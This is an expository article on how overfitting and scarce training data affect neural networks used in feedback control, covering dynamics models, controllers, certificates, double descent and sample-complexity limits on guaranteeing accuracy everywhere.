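# Overfitting and Limited Training Data in Neural Networks Used for Control

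## Neural networks in a feedback loop

Engineers fit a neural network used for control to recorded or simulated data, then place it in a feedback system where its output steers a vehicle, a robot or an industrial process. The network can match this finite sample closely and still give bad outputs elsewhere. It may have overfitted, meaning that it learned accidental patterns in the sample and has a much larger error on new data, or the sample may leave out conditions that the machine later meets. A controller's bad output moves the machine, and the network must compute its next output from the resulting state, whereas an image classifier's error makes only one answer wrong.

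Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, traces early work on using neural networks for control to the 1960s and a second period of interest to the 1980s and 1990s. He attributes the current revival to faster hardware, open-source software, large datasets, standard simulated tasks, better algorithms and deeper networks. Most networks used for control are feedforward, meaning that they consist of a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function, commonly the ReLU, which returns max(0, z) for an input z. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, written θ, and training is the search for good values of them.

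### Plant, state, action and controller

Control engineers call the physical system they want to steer the plant. Its state is the collection of numbers that describes it at one moment. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, ask that the state suffice for predicting future motion, so that nobody needs to know the past as well. For planets the state is their positions and velocities. The controller, or policy, is the rule that turns the measured state into an action, and the closed loop is plant and controller running together:

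x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

u(t) = π(x(t))

Here t counts time steps, x(t) is the state, u(t) the action, f the plant's dynamics and π the controller.

Cruise control, which Chrysler introduced on its 1958 Imperial, is an everyday case. The plant is the car, the state is its speed and the action is the force from the engine. A 1997 tutorial, *Example: Modeling a Cruise Control System*, gives the car a mass of 1,000 kg and a drag of 50 newtons for every metre per second of speed, so a steady 500 N holds it at 10 m/s. In steps of one second, the dynamics are approximately

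x(t+1) = 0.95 x(t) + 0.001 u(t).

A simple controller for a desired speed of 10 m/s is u = 450 × (10 − x). From rest it commands 4,500 N, and one second later the car is moving at 4.5 m/s. The rule then gives 2,475 N, which brings the car to 6.75 m/s after another second and 7.875 m/s a second after that. The gap to 9 m/s halves each second, and the car settles at that speed, 1 m/s below the target, because the rule produces force only while some error remains. Engineers usually remove this remaining error by adding a term that accumulates the error over time. Each action depends on the current speed, which in turn depends on all the earlier actions.

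In a real loop, the controller's sensor readings may be noisy or incomplete, and outside disturbances affect the plant. In *Cruise control*, Murray and Åström (2019) name changes in the slope of the road as the main disturbance to a car's speed. Feedback is useful largely because it reduces the effect of such disturbances and of flaws in the components. It can also cause problems that neither the controller nor the plant would cause alone, such as oscillation or runaway behaviour.

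### The jobs a network can do

Everett lists four uses for a network in control, and the training data differ with each.

A learned dynamics model replaces f and predicts the next state from the current state and action. Its training examples are triples (x(t), u(t), x(t+1)) from the plant's operating logs, experiments on the plant, or a simulator. Engineers use such a model when they have no accurate equations for the plant, or when the equations are too complicated to use. The controller uses the model's predictions to choose actions, so prediction errors affect the plant.

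A network can also replace π. One way to train it is behaviour cloning, which records an expert, such as a human driver, and fits the network to the recorded pairs of state and action. The expert can also be a slow algorithm. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) starts from a safe controller that must solve a minimisation problem at every state. The method trains a network on pairs of problem data and computed solution, so the problem need not be solved while the plant is running. At CERN, the particle-physics laboratory, engineers have approximated a cooling tower's model predictive controller (one that repeatedly optimises a sequence of future actions) in the same way, as Fink, Adiego and colleagues report in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (2025). A network can also be trained to approximate a lookup table. Clavière,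 Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, study ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in which 45 small networks approximate lookup tables of more than 2 GB and need about 3 MB. Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The algorithm tries actions, usually in simulation, and adjusts the controller to collect more of a numerical reward.

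In state and parameter estimation, the network uses sensor signals to infer a quantity that the controller needs but no sensor measures directly. Its training examples pair signals with known values of that quantity. Fink and colleagues cite a CERN project that estimates the parameters of radiation monitors.

The last of the four networks represents a certificate and does not steer the system. A certificate is a function of the system's state that proves the loop safe or stable if it satisfies certain conditions throughout the operating domain (the states and circumstances in which the system is meant to work). The network is trained on states from that domain. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to fit a candidate, search for states where it violates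 the conditions, add those counterexamples to the data and fit again.

Data for any of these tasks can be scarce. Everett notes that deep learning typically needs very large amounts of data, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect. Operators are least willing to collect it in states close to an accident.

### Training as the minimisation of an average

Where the examples come with right answers, training has one form whatever the job. Write z for the network's input, y for the desired output and g(z; θ) for what the network returns. A loss function ℓ scores each error, for instance by its square. Over n examples the empirical loss, or training loss, is

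Lₙ(θ) = (1/n) [ℓ(g(z₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(g(zₙ; θ), yₙ)].

Training adjusts θ in small steps that reduce this number. (Reinforcement learning puts the reward collected over trajectories in place of the loss, and again averages over a finite number of them.) What the engineer would like to minimise is the expected loss, the average over every example that the source of the data could produce:

L(θ) = E[ℓ(g(z; θ), y)], with (z, y) drawn from the distribution D.

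L(θ) is the network's generalisation error, its expected error on new data from the same distribution. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) instead uses "generalisation error" for the difference L(θ) − Lₙ(θ), but "generalisation gap" is a clearer term for that difference.

Nobody can compute L(θ), because D is unknown, and the training loss is an unreliable substitute. The average loss on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss for a function fixed in advance, but training selects a network because it does well on the sample. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows that a linear predictor can exactly fit any set of target values, even random ones, when there are at least as many features as data points and the data points are linearly independent. A training loss of zero may therefore be weak evidence of low loss on new data.

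Engineers therefore split the data into three sets. The training set determines θ. The validation set helps the engineer choose among networks, for example their size or when to stop training. Because the engineer picks the network that scores best on the validation set, the best of twenty candidates will tend to look better there than it really is. The engineer therefore keeps back a test set and uses it once, at the end. In data from a plant, successive seconds of one drive are nearly identical, so if they fall on both sides of the split, the test mostly measures memorization. Assigning each drive entirely to one set avoids this.

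A clean test set gives an unbiased estimate of L(θ) if its examples come from D. *The Method of Gaps* (2024) notes that a small difference between training and test performance on some test sets does not guarantee a small difference on others. It also says that practitioners use this comparison more than any other tool.

### Safety as a claim about every state

Control engineers and safety engineers ask for different things. Fink and colleagues illustrate this with a temperature. "The temperature should stabilize around 30°C" is a functional requirement, and a network that is good on average may well meet it. "The temperature must never go above 60°C" is a safety requirement, and "never" leaves no room for an average. Lv and colleagues state the general form. Fix a set X₀ of permitted starting states and a set of unsafe states. The closed loop is safe if

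for every x(0) in X₀ and every t ≥ 0, x(t) lies outside the unsafe set.

This claim differs from a low test loss in two ways. It covers every starting state, however rare, so a single counterexample refutes it. It also concerns the plant's states over time, whereas a test of the network alone concerns one output for one input. Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, stress that the loop's behaviour depends on the physics as much as on the network. A network that is safe in one car could be unsafe in a heavier one.

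The cruise controller shows how much the two standards can differ. Suppose that a network replaces the rule u = 450 × (10 − x) and that its testers draw speeds evenly between 0 and 30 m/s. The network is exact everywhere except in a band 0.03 m/s wide, centred on 9 m/s, where it commands 2,000 N too much. The band holds a thousandth of the test distribution, so the average error is only 2 N, compared with forces in the thousands of newtons. A test set of 500 speeds has a 60% chance of missing the band. But the loop settles at 9 m/s, so the car enters the band about ten seconds after starting, gains 2 m/s in one second, and drifts back towards 9 m/s. This surge repeats every nine seconds for as long as the controller is on. A second network that commands 2 N too much at every speed has the same average error, and therefore the same loss, but its car settles at 9.004 m/s.

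Testing the closed loop would expose the surging car at once, and engineers do test this way. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) reports 1,000 simulated trajectories under a fixed network controller, all of which stayed inside the prescribed safe sets and reached the target. It concludes, at 99.9% confidence, that a new trajectory will do the same. The figure is consistent with a simple counting argument. If the new trajectory comes from the same distribution as the others, the chance that it is the worst of the 1,001 is at most one in 1,001. This is much better evidence than a test loss because it concerns the states of the plant. But it only describes a distribution of trajectories, and a system that makes 10,000 runs a day could fail ten times a day without contradicting it. Clavière and colleagues quote a typical aeronautical requirement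 that catastrophic failures have a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Supporting that with the same counting argument would take about a billion hours without a failure.

Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, argue that the central difficulty of drawing guarantees from data is that a finite record cannot contain all of a system's behaviours. Any guarantee therefore has to extend to behaviour that nobody observed. It can be distributional, like the one from the 1,000 trajectories, or worst-case, which requires more than the sample alone.

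### Examples as a specification

Conventional safety engineering verifies software against a specification. In aeronautics, as Clavière and colleagues describe, engineers refine the requirements on the aircraft until each component, including software, has a correct and complete description of what it must do. They then verify that the component does exactly that. The industry's software standard, DO-178C, prescribes the verification.

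This procedure fails for neural networks in two places. Usually the only description of what the network should do is a set of examples, which Clavière and colleagues call a "*pointwise*, *non-comprehensive* specification". Ten thousand pairs of speed and force give the right force for at most ten thousand speeds. Infinitely many functions fit all the pairs but differ at the speeds in between, including one with a 2,000 N spike in a gap. An engineer looking at the pairs would guess that the force should vary smoothly, and would probably be right, but that guess relies on knowledge of cars that isn't in the data.

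The second problem would remain even with a complete specification, because training does not guarantee that the network follows it exactly, and a check may find that it does not. ACAS Xu comes close to this case, since its lookup tables give an advisory for each encounter they cover and the networks only approximate the tables. Clavière and colleagues therefore do not specify the network by itself. They set a requirement for the aircraft and controller together, and try to show that no encounter in the permitted range ends in a collision, whether or not the networks agree with the tables.

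## How overfitting harms a learned model or controller

The 2,000 N spike in the cruise controller was hypothetical, but training can produce smaller errors of the same kind, often because the recorded data are noisy. In a simpler plant, x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), an operator steers towards x = 0 by applying u = −0.2x, which removes a fifth of the remaining distance at each step. An engineer logs the operator's states and actions for behaviour cloning, and the logging equipment adds an error of up to ±0.01 to each action. At x = 0.03 the operator applies −0.006 but the log records +0.004, and at x = −0.03 the operator applies +0.006 but the log records −0.004. A curve through these two records slopes upwards between them, whereas the operator's law slopes downwards.

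### How a network absorbs noise

Each recorded output is a true value plus an error, yᵢ = g*(zᵢ) + εᵢ, and the training algorithm receives only the sum. Early in training, the largest reductions in loss come from trends that many examples share, such as the slope of −0.2. Once the network reproduces the trend, most of the remaining loss comes from noise. A network with few parameters cannot reduce this loss much further, but a more flexible one can do so by bending its curve towards individual records. The algorithm keeps making these adjustments because each one lowers the training loss.

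Suppose training continues until the loss is zero. At a recorded state, the network then returns the true action plus the error in that record. A new measurement at the same state has a new error, so the network's expected squared error against that measurement is 2σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. The operator's own law would have an expected squared error of σ². Between recorded states, the network's error can be much larger, because its output has to swing from one noisy value to the next.

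A sample can also contain coincidences unrelated to noise. If every recorded drive up a steep hill took place in the rain, a network that receives the wiper signal could use it as a substitute for the slope of the road. Its training loss would be low, but it would perform poorly on hills in dry weather.

Engineers detect overfitting by computing the loss on a validation set during training. At first the training and validation losses fall together. When the network begins to overfit, the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss levels off or rises. If both losses stay high, the network is underfitting, which means it has not learned even the trend common to both sets.

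Liu and Liu (2021), in *IADA*, measured a rise and fall of this sort in a network that infers what a person is doing, so that a robot can work alongside them. The person assembles LEGO pieces at a table. From about 0.3 seconds of wrist positions, the network decides whether the person is assembling, reaching for a piece, retrieving one or doing something irrelevant. It has a single hidden layer of 32 neurons. Liu and Liu trained it on two trials and tested it on a third, with the following validation accuracy after a given number of epochs (passes through the training data):

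| Epochs | Ordinary training | COAP | IADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 81.99% | 77.94% | 82.53% |
| 1,000 | 85.92% | 77.95% | 85.48% |
| 2,000 | 85.26% | 81.66% | 88.75% |
| 3,000 | 82.97% | 83.95% | 89.52% |
| 4,000 | 82.86% | 83.95% | 90.83% |
| 5,000 | 81.55% | 83.95% | 92.03% |

COAP is a robust training method that discourages the network from changing its output within a small distance of a training example. IADA searches for inputs near the network's decision boundary and adds them to the training data, labeled by a human expert where necessary, so it uses more information than ordinary training does.

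Liu and Liu attribute the fall from 85.92% to 81.55% to overfitting. The shape of the curve supports this explanation, though a single held-out trial is a small test. The effect is not universal. In their second task, where a camera-based network judges whether a person wants the robot to hand over a tool, accuracy under ordinary training was 86.53% at both 500 and 1,500 epochs.

### Bias and variance

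The classical account of overfitting imagines that the engineer repeats the whole exercise many times, each time collecting a fresh sample and training a fresh network. Write ḡ(z) for the average of these networks' outputs at input z. The expected squared error on a new measurement at z is then

σ² + [ḡ(z) − g*(z)]² + Var[g(z)].

The noise in the new measurement contributes σ², which no model can remove. The middle term is the square of the bias, the error that remains after averaging the model's output over samples. Bias is large when the model is too inflexible to fit the true function. The last term is the variance, which measures how much the model's output changes from one sample to another. A more flexible model usually has less bias and more variance.

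System identification, the branch of control engineering that builds models of plants from data, has a formula for the variance. *Deep networks for system identification* (2023), a survey, gives it for a model structure that contains the true system. The covariance of the fitted parameters is about 2σ²H⁻¹/N, where N is the number of samples and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss. Substituting this into the expected loss gives, for m parameters,

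loss on new data ≈ σ²(1 + m/N), training loss ≈ σ²(1 − m/N).

With 40 parameters and 400 samples, the training loss is about 10% below the noise level and the loss on new data is about 10% above it. Every unnecessary parameter widens the gap between the two losses. The field therefore traditionally advised parsimony, which means choosing the smallest model that can describe the plant.

### Double descent

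The formula applies when N is much larger than m, but modern networks often have more parameters than training examples. Many of these networks still predict well, so validation error does not always follow the classical U-shape, in which it first falls and then rises as the model grows.

Ribeiro, Hendriks and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Occam's Razor in System Identification*, looked for an explanation in data from dynamical systems. They simulated a nonlinear system with noise and recorded 400 training samples and 100 test samples. Their model predicts the next output from the last two inputs and outputs. It is a weighted sum of m cosine functions with fixed, random frequencies, so fitting sets only the weights. They varied m from 40 to 400,000 and repeated each experiment ten times.

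The test error followed the U-shape up to a high peak at m = 400, where the model first has enough weights to fit all 400 samples exactly. Beyond the peak it fell a second time, which is why the phenomenon is called double descent. The same pattern appeared in free-run simulation, where the model receives its own earlier predictions instead of measured outputs, and with measurements from a real machine in which two electric motors drive a pulley through a flexible belt.

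The error peaks at m = 400 because essentially only one set of weights fits the data exactly, and it usually contains very large values that nearly cancel at the training points. With more cosines, infinitely many sets fit, and the procedure selects the one with the smallest sum of squares. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the size of the weights also peaks at m = 400 and then declines along with the error. They used fixed cosines, and random forests in another experiment, so the link to trained neural networks is indirect and relies on an approximation in which a very wide network behaves like the fixed-cosine model.

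State estimation has the same peak in error. Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, reconstructed the sea-surface temperature at 44,219 points from a few sensors, representing each temperature map as a combination of 100 fixed patterns. Without regularisation, the reconstruction error typically rose sharply as the number of sensors approached 100, because the calculation there greatly amplifies measurement noise or variation that the patterns leave out. Klishin and colleagues point out that engineers commonly use equal numbers of sensors and patterns in this kind of model, and that this is the worst choice. Going from 60 sensors to 100 could therefore make the estimate worse.

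Statisticians often call an exact fit to noisy data that still predicts well "benign overfitting". *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) argues for "benign interpolation" instead, because "overfitting" already implies poor prediction, whereas "interpolation" means only an exact fit to the training data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces the effect with a polynomial of order 150. The penalty on each term grows with its order, so the fit uses low-order terms wherever they suffice. The polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve, yet it can also fit pure noise exactly. On Wilson's account, flexibility does little harm when training favors simple solutions among those that fit. This explains why a large network can have a low average error, but a feedback loop also depends on something that average error does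 not measure.

### Why slopes matter in a loop

Near a resting state, the closed loop multiplies any small deviation by a nearly constant factor at each step. This factor is the slope of the map from x(t) to x(t+1). If its absolute value is below 1, the deviation dies out and the resting state is stable; if it is above 1, the deviation grows. For the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), the factor is 1 plus the slope of the controller, so the operator's law u = −0.2x gives a factor of 0.8.

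Suppose that the network has learned

u = −0.2x + 0.01 sin(50x).

This curve passes almost exactly through the two noisy records at x = ±0.03. Its error never exceeds 0.01, and on test states spread evenly between −1 and 1, it accounts for 99.6% of the variance in the operator's actions. But the ripple has a slope of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 at x = 0, so near the origin the loop multiplies the state by about 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 at each step, which makes the origin unstable. A state of 0.001 grows to 0.0013, then 0.0017, and reaches about 0.042 after 20 steps. It settles near 0.0425, where the ripple cancels the correction 0.2x. A state that starts on the negative side settles near −0.0425.

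If the ripple has the opposite sign, u = −0.2x − 0.01 sin(50x), the average and worst-case errors are the same as before, but the factor at the origin is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the state converges to zero from any start. A smaller error can still make the origin unstable. A ripple of 0.001 sin(250x) is ten times smaller and gives a factor of 1.05.

The damage in this example is limited because the error is at most 0.01. The next state is therefore never larger in size than 0.8|x| + 0.01, so the loop must end up within 0.05 of the target. An offset of 0.0425 might be harmless for a lane position measured in metres but ruinous in a machine tool. The bound depends on the intended law having a comfortable margin of stability.

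An overfitted dynamics model causes similar trouble. Suppose a network has learned x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) − 0.01 sin(50u(t)) for the same plant. An engineer who examines the model's slope near u = 0 would conclude that the plant responds to small actions half as strongly as it really does, and would choose u = −2x to bring the state to zero in one step. The real plant's state would then alternate between x and −x for as long as the loop runs.

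### Exact fits to noisy data

The ripple is an invented function, but a network that fits noisy data exactly will probably have steep slopes too. If 400 records are spread evenly over the states from −1 to 1, neighbours are about 0.005 apart. When the errors in two neighbouring records differ by 0.01, the average slope of the fitted curve between them is wrong by 2. More data makes the exact fit steeper because the records are closer together, and with 4,000 records the same difference in errors makes the slope wrong by 20.

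*Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) proves a general result of this kind for kernel regression, which approximates very wide networks. When the number of input dimensions is fixed, as it is for the state of a given plant, a model that overfits noisy data can approach the best possible average error only if its derivatives become large. The models that achieve this consist of a smooth curve plus narrow spikes at the data points. Very wide ReLU networks do not normally produce such spikes, but Haas and colleagues obtained them by adding a small, high-frequency sine wave to the activation function, and the resulting networks predicted well on average. They studied only prediction. In a control loop, such a sine wave could act like the ripple above.

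Smoother exact fits can have an average error that more data won't remove. In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) study functions that pass through every noisy data point and are nearly as smooth as any such function can be. They prove that, in fixed dimension and for a certain range of smoothness measures, the average error of these functions stays above a positive constant however many samples there are. Together with the result on spiky fits, which may have the wrong slope at the resting state, this suggests that a control engineer should not fit noisy data exactly.

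A model with low average error can also be sensitive to individual training records. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) explains that replacing one training sample can noticeably change an interpolating model, mostly in ways that hardly affect the average error. For a controller, those changes could fall in the narrow range of states where it usually operates.

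### Overfitting to a simulator

Reinforcement learning in a simulator has no logging noise unless somebody adds it, and the algorithm can generate as many time steps as computing power permits. But the sample is still small in other respects. A million steps on ten road maps cover only ten maps, and a simulator that uses one value for the robot's mass produces data for only that mass.

A driving policy trained on too few scenarios can learn those road layouts without learning to drive in general. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) shows this effect in self-play, where copies of one policy share the road and learn from their encounters. The experiments varied the number of training scenarios, each of which supplies a road layout with initial positions and speeds, and kept the reward the same. The trained policy's at-fault collision rate was 14% with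 10 scenarios and between 0.5% and 1% with 50,000. Against replayed human traffic, collisions fell from 25.2% to 2%.

Two smaller driving studies had similar results. *DRARL* (2025) presents a method for repairing a driving policy after disengagements, when a human has to take over from the automated system. Its baseline policy, trained directly on the logs of 5% of the disengagement cases, passed only slightly more than half of the similar test cases. The study suggests that overfitting to specific patterns was the cause. In *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* (2025), agents trained on 1,000 scenarios of a single type performed well on that type but poorly on others. This is partly a case of distribution shift, because the scenario type changed.

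A policy can even adapt to one particular machine. The robots in *Physical Atari* (2026) play Atari games by working a physical game controller. After each policy had trained for six hours on one robot, the experimenters tested it on that robot and on a second robot of identical construction. In all six games, the policy did measurably better on the robot it had trained on. In Pong, slight differences in timing hurt performance badly. Further training on the second robot improved the policy.

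Controllers designed with reinforcement learning can also be sensitive to physical errors in the simulator, as Xu and Tran's *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes in a study of balancing a pole on a moving cart. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), an unconstrained policy for a robotic fish converged in simulation on a small, fast flutter of the tail. The simplified fluid model, whose coefficients came from moderate swimming motions, could not distinguish this flutter from a large, slow stroke. The paper interprets the result as showing that a policy will exploit whatever its simulator cannot distinguish, but does not claim to have proved this. The experimenters never ran the unconstrained policy on the real fish, so its performance there is unknown.

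### Remedies

The usual remedies for overfitting accept some bias to reduce variance. They can reduce the average error considerably, but each still leaves a different way for the control loop to fail.

Regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss, for example λ times the sum of the squared parameters. Its effect is easiest to see for a single coefficient with true value c, which the data determine with variance v. Multiplying the estimate by a factor a gives an expected squared error of

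(1 − a)²c² + a²v.

The first term is squared bias and the second is variance. The best factor is a = c²/(c² + v), which is always below 1. It is close to 1 for a strong trend and zero for a ripple that doesn't exist in the plant. In the sea-temperature study of Klishin and colleagues, a penalty based on the expected noise removed the error peak. In the driving study, the experimenters kept the policy close to one cloned from 30 minutes of human driving. As the number of scenarios rose from 10 to 50,000, its at-fault collision rate against replayed human traffic fell from 14% to 0.7%, compared with a fall from 25.2% to 2% without this regularisation.

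However, the penalty does not take the loop's stability into account. If it shrinks the example's ripple from 0.01 to 0.003, the factor at the origin becomes 0.95 and the loop is stable. If it shrinks the ripple only to 0.005, the factor is 1.05 and the loop is unstable. Validation error would improve in both cases.

Early stopping ends training when the validation loss stops improving, before the network fits the individual records too closely. In the LEGO task, stopping at 1,000 epochs instead of 5,000 would have saved 4.37 percentage points. The stopping time depends on an average over the validation set, so a rare, dangerous error has little influence on it. The network also learns some noise along with the trend before training stops.

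A limit on the Lipschitz constant directly bounds how steep the controller can be. A controller has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Setting K = 0.25 rules out the ripple law, whose slope at the origin is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. The limit also stops the network's output from swinging wildly between data points. But it doesn't restrict the sign of the slope, so it still allows a slope of +0.1 near the origin, which makes the loop's factor 1.1.

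A better design fixes u = −0.2x and lets the network add only a correction that is zero at x = 0 and has a Lipschitz constant below 0.2. Every deviation then shrinks, so the origin is stable. This proof requires exact knowledge of the plant, which constraining the network does not provide.

Enforcing smoothness can also be a mistake. In the LEGO task, COAP prevented the late decline, but its best accuracy was 83.95%, compared with 85.92% for ordinary training. In the handover task, COAP did better than ordinary training, 87.73% to 86.53%. *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems* (Liu, 2023) reports a worse result for another form of adversarial training, which finds slightly altered inputs that change the network's answer and trains on them with the original label. Accuracy in the LEGO task fell to 58.52% after 5,000 epochs. Many of the altered inputs had the wrong label,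 because a small change in a wrist's path can mean that the person is doing something else.

Building known physics into a model leaves fewer parameters to estimate from data. For the cruise controller, an engineer who trusts the equation x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) needs to estimate only a and b. By the classical formula, 400 samples then give an excess error of 0.5% of the noise level, compared with 10% for a model with 40 parameters. But the model will be biased wherever the equation is wrong, for instance at high speed, where air resistance grows faster than speed. Wilson recommends favoring the known structure without strictly enforcing it, so that the model can depart from it where the data don't fit. This usually lowers the bias, but it also makes the model somewhat more sensitive to noise.

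The fish study instead restricted the controller. Its policy could adjust only a handful of parameters of a swimming gait, so the simulator had to be right only for the motions those parameters can produce, which do not include the flutter. The safety of those motions still depends on a fluid model that omits unsteady vortices, and restricting the controller does not show where that omission matters.

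## Why a small training set cannot guarantee accuracy everywhere

Noise and coincidences in the sample are not the only reasons why a network fails on new states. Even clean data leave its output free to vary between the training points. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, give an example with a single input x between 0 and 1. They trained a feedforward network on 1,000 uniformly distributed samples of the function

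log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x).

The network's average absolute error over the interval was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, 68 times the average. Errors above 0.095, half the maximum, could have covered at most 3% of the interval, or the average would have been higher. A random test point would usually miss those regions, but a feedback loop may settle in one, as the surging car did.

### Covering the operating domain

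A network with a small average error can still have an arbitrarily large error at some inputs, unless something limits how abruptly the error can change between inputs. With such a limit, an engineer can calculate how many samples are needed to guarantee accuracy everywhere.

The engineer wants to establish that c(x) ≤ 0 at every state x, where c(x) might be the number of degrees by which the temperature will exceed its limit at the next step. Measurements at a finite set of states give c ≤ −m each time, so m is the safety margin. If the slope of c is at most Λ, then at a distance r from a sample

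c(x) ≤ −m + Λr,

which is at most zero as long as r ≤ m/Λ. The measurements therefore prove the condition if every state lies within m/Λ of a sample. If a state lies farther away than that, and the margins around it are no larger than m, then a function that agrees with all the measurements and respects the slope limit could still be positive there.

Suppose m = 0.1, Λ = 10, and each of the d state variables is scaled to run from 0 to 1. Every state must then lie within 0.01 of a sample. If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, each sample covers a cube with sides of 0.02. Fifty such cubes fit along each axis, so covering the whole domain takes 50^d samples. A single spike of height 0.1 whose sides have slope 10 fits inside one uncovered cube. The last column below gives the average error it causes, which is 0.1 × 0.02^d/(d + 1).

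| State variables | Samples needed | Average error from one spike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.000013 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |

With six variables, an error spike that uses up the entire safety margin adds less than a trillionth to the average error, far too little to detect with an ordinary test set. Checking every point in the six-variable grid would take six months with a simulator that evaluates 1,000 states a second, and almost 500 years with a plant that yields one sample a second.

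These counts assume an ideal grid, whereas random samples form clusters and leave gaps. With two variables, having a sample in each of 10,000 squares with sides of 0.01 guarantees coverage, but filling every square takes about 98,000 random draws on average.

Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, describe this check as one of three common ways to verify a learned certificate, and note that some methods use an adaptive grid. An adaptive grid can need far fewer samples, because each sample covers a larger region where the margin is larger. At a state with a margin of 1 instead of 0.1, one sample covers a cube ten times as wide, which in six variables has a million times the volume. But the grid still has to be fine wherever c approaches zero, because the margin there is small.

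The slope limit is also a weak point because it has to be a true upper bound. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) suggests estimating the plant's slope from pairs of sampled states, but according to the paper, this gives only a lower bound on the true maximum. If the true maximum is 20 rather than 10, the six-variable grid needs 64 times as many points. The paper's own sample requirement also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

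The covering argument gives no guarantee for plants whose slope has no finite limit. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) applies the argument to learned dynamics models. If the plant and the model both have slopes of at most L, the model's error is at most ε at every checked state, and every state lies within ρ of a checked one, then the error is at most ε + 2Lρ everywhere, because the plant and the model can each change by at most Lρ between a state and the nearest checked one. In the paper's cart example, a model that omits a wall would have an error of 4.2. With high probability, the check rules out an error of that size for any plant and model with slopes up to 5.77, and the plant's ordinary slope is 1.27. But the wall resets the cart's state abruptly, so the real slope there is unbounded and the guarantee does not apply. Legged robots and grippers have the same problem whenever they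 make contact with something.

### A limit on every learning algorithm

Berner and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows exponentially for any algorithm, including those that don't rely on covering, if all that is known about the unknown function is that some ReLU network of a given size computes it.

Their theorem considers every ReLU network with d inputs between 0 and 1, L layers (at least three), at most 3d neurons per layer, and weights and constants no larger than c in absolute value. The algorithm may ask for the function's value at N points of its choice. If it can recover every such network with a worst-case error of at most 1/1024, then

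N ≥ 2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2)).

For d = 3, L = 3 and c = 2, this is about 3.0 million samples, although the network has only 136 weights and constants. For d = 15, L = 7 and c = 2, it is about 10¹⁶⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the universe.

The proof uses functions that are zero except for a narrow bump. Three ReLU neurons can produce a triangular hat of height 1 in one input. A later neuron can add the d hats, subtract d − 1 and return zero if the result is negative, so its output is positive only where all inputs are near the bump's centre. If the domain has more separate places for a bump than the algorithm has samples, at least one place contains no sample. The samples are then all zero whether the function is zero everywhere or has a bump in that place, so whatever the algorithm returns will be wrong for one of the two functions by at least half the bump's height.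 Each additional layer multiplies the slope that the weights allow and permits a taller bump, which is why the bound grows so quickly with c and L.

Adaptive sampling, where the algorithm chooses each new point based on the earlier values, does not help. As long as those values are all zero, the algorithm chooses the same points as it would for the zero function, and those points miss some bump. Random sampling doesn't help much either, because with enough locations for the bump, at least half of the possible bumps avoid all the samples, whichever points the algorithm draws.

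The theorem requires far fewer samples when larger errors are permitted. Its bound is proportional to ε^(−d), where ε is the permitted error and d is the number of inputs. For the network with three inputs, the bound falls from 3.0 million samples at an error of 1/1024 to about 2,800 at 0.01 and only 3 at 0.1. The outputs of such a network can be as large as 2,630, so an error of 1/1024 is a very strict requirement. Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of samples the best algorithm needs, which is about 8 × 10¹⁸ for this network. They suspect that neither bound is optimal. The true number for a given controller could therefore lie almost anywhere in a huge range, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the requirement grows than for planning data collection.

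Their experiments show the same effect on a small scale. In 8,640 training runs, networks used 100 to 100,000 samples to learn to approximate other networks with random weights. The worst-case errors were clearly larger than the average ones, and for networks with one input, the worst-case errors seemed to level off as the number of samples increased. In one case with 100 samples, the average error was 0.00024 and the worst-case error was 0.0027, because the target function had spikes between the samples. Some of the error in such runs may come from the training algorithm, which does not always reach the accuracy possible with the given samples.

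Controlling average error takes far fewer samples than guaranteeing accuracy everywhere. For squared error, standard learning theory gives sample sizes that grow only polynomially with d, because a missed bump adds little to the average. These sample sizes depend on a measure of complexity that grows with the numbers of weights and layers, and a network with 3d neurons per layer has on the order of d² weights per layer. The results assume an algorithm that finds the network with the lowest training loss, which may take an impractical amount of computation.

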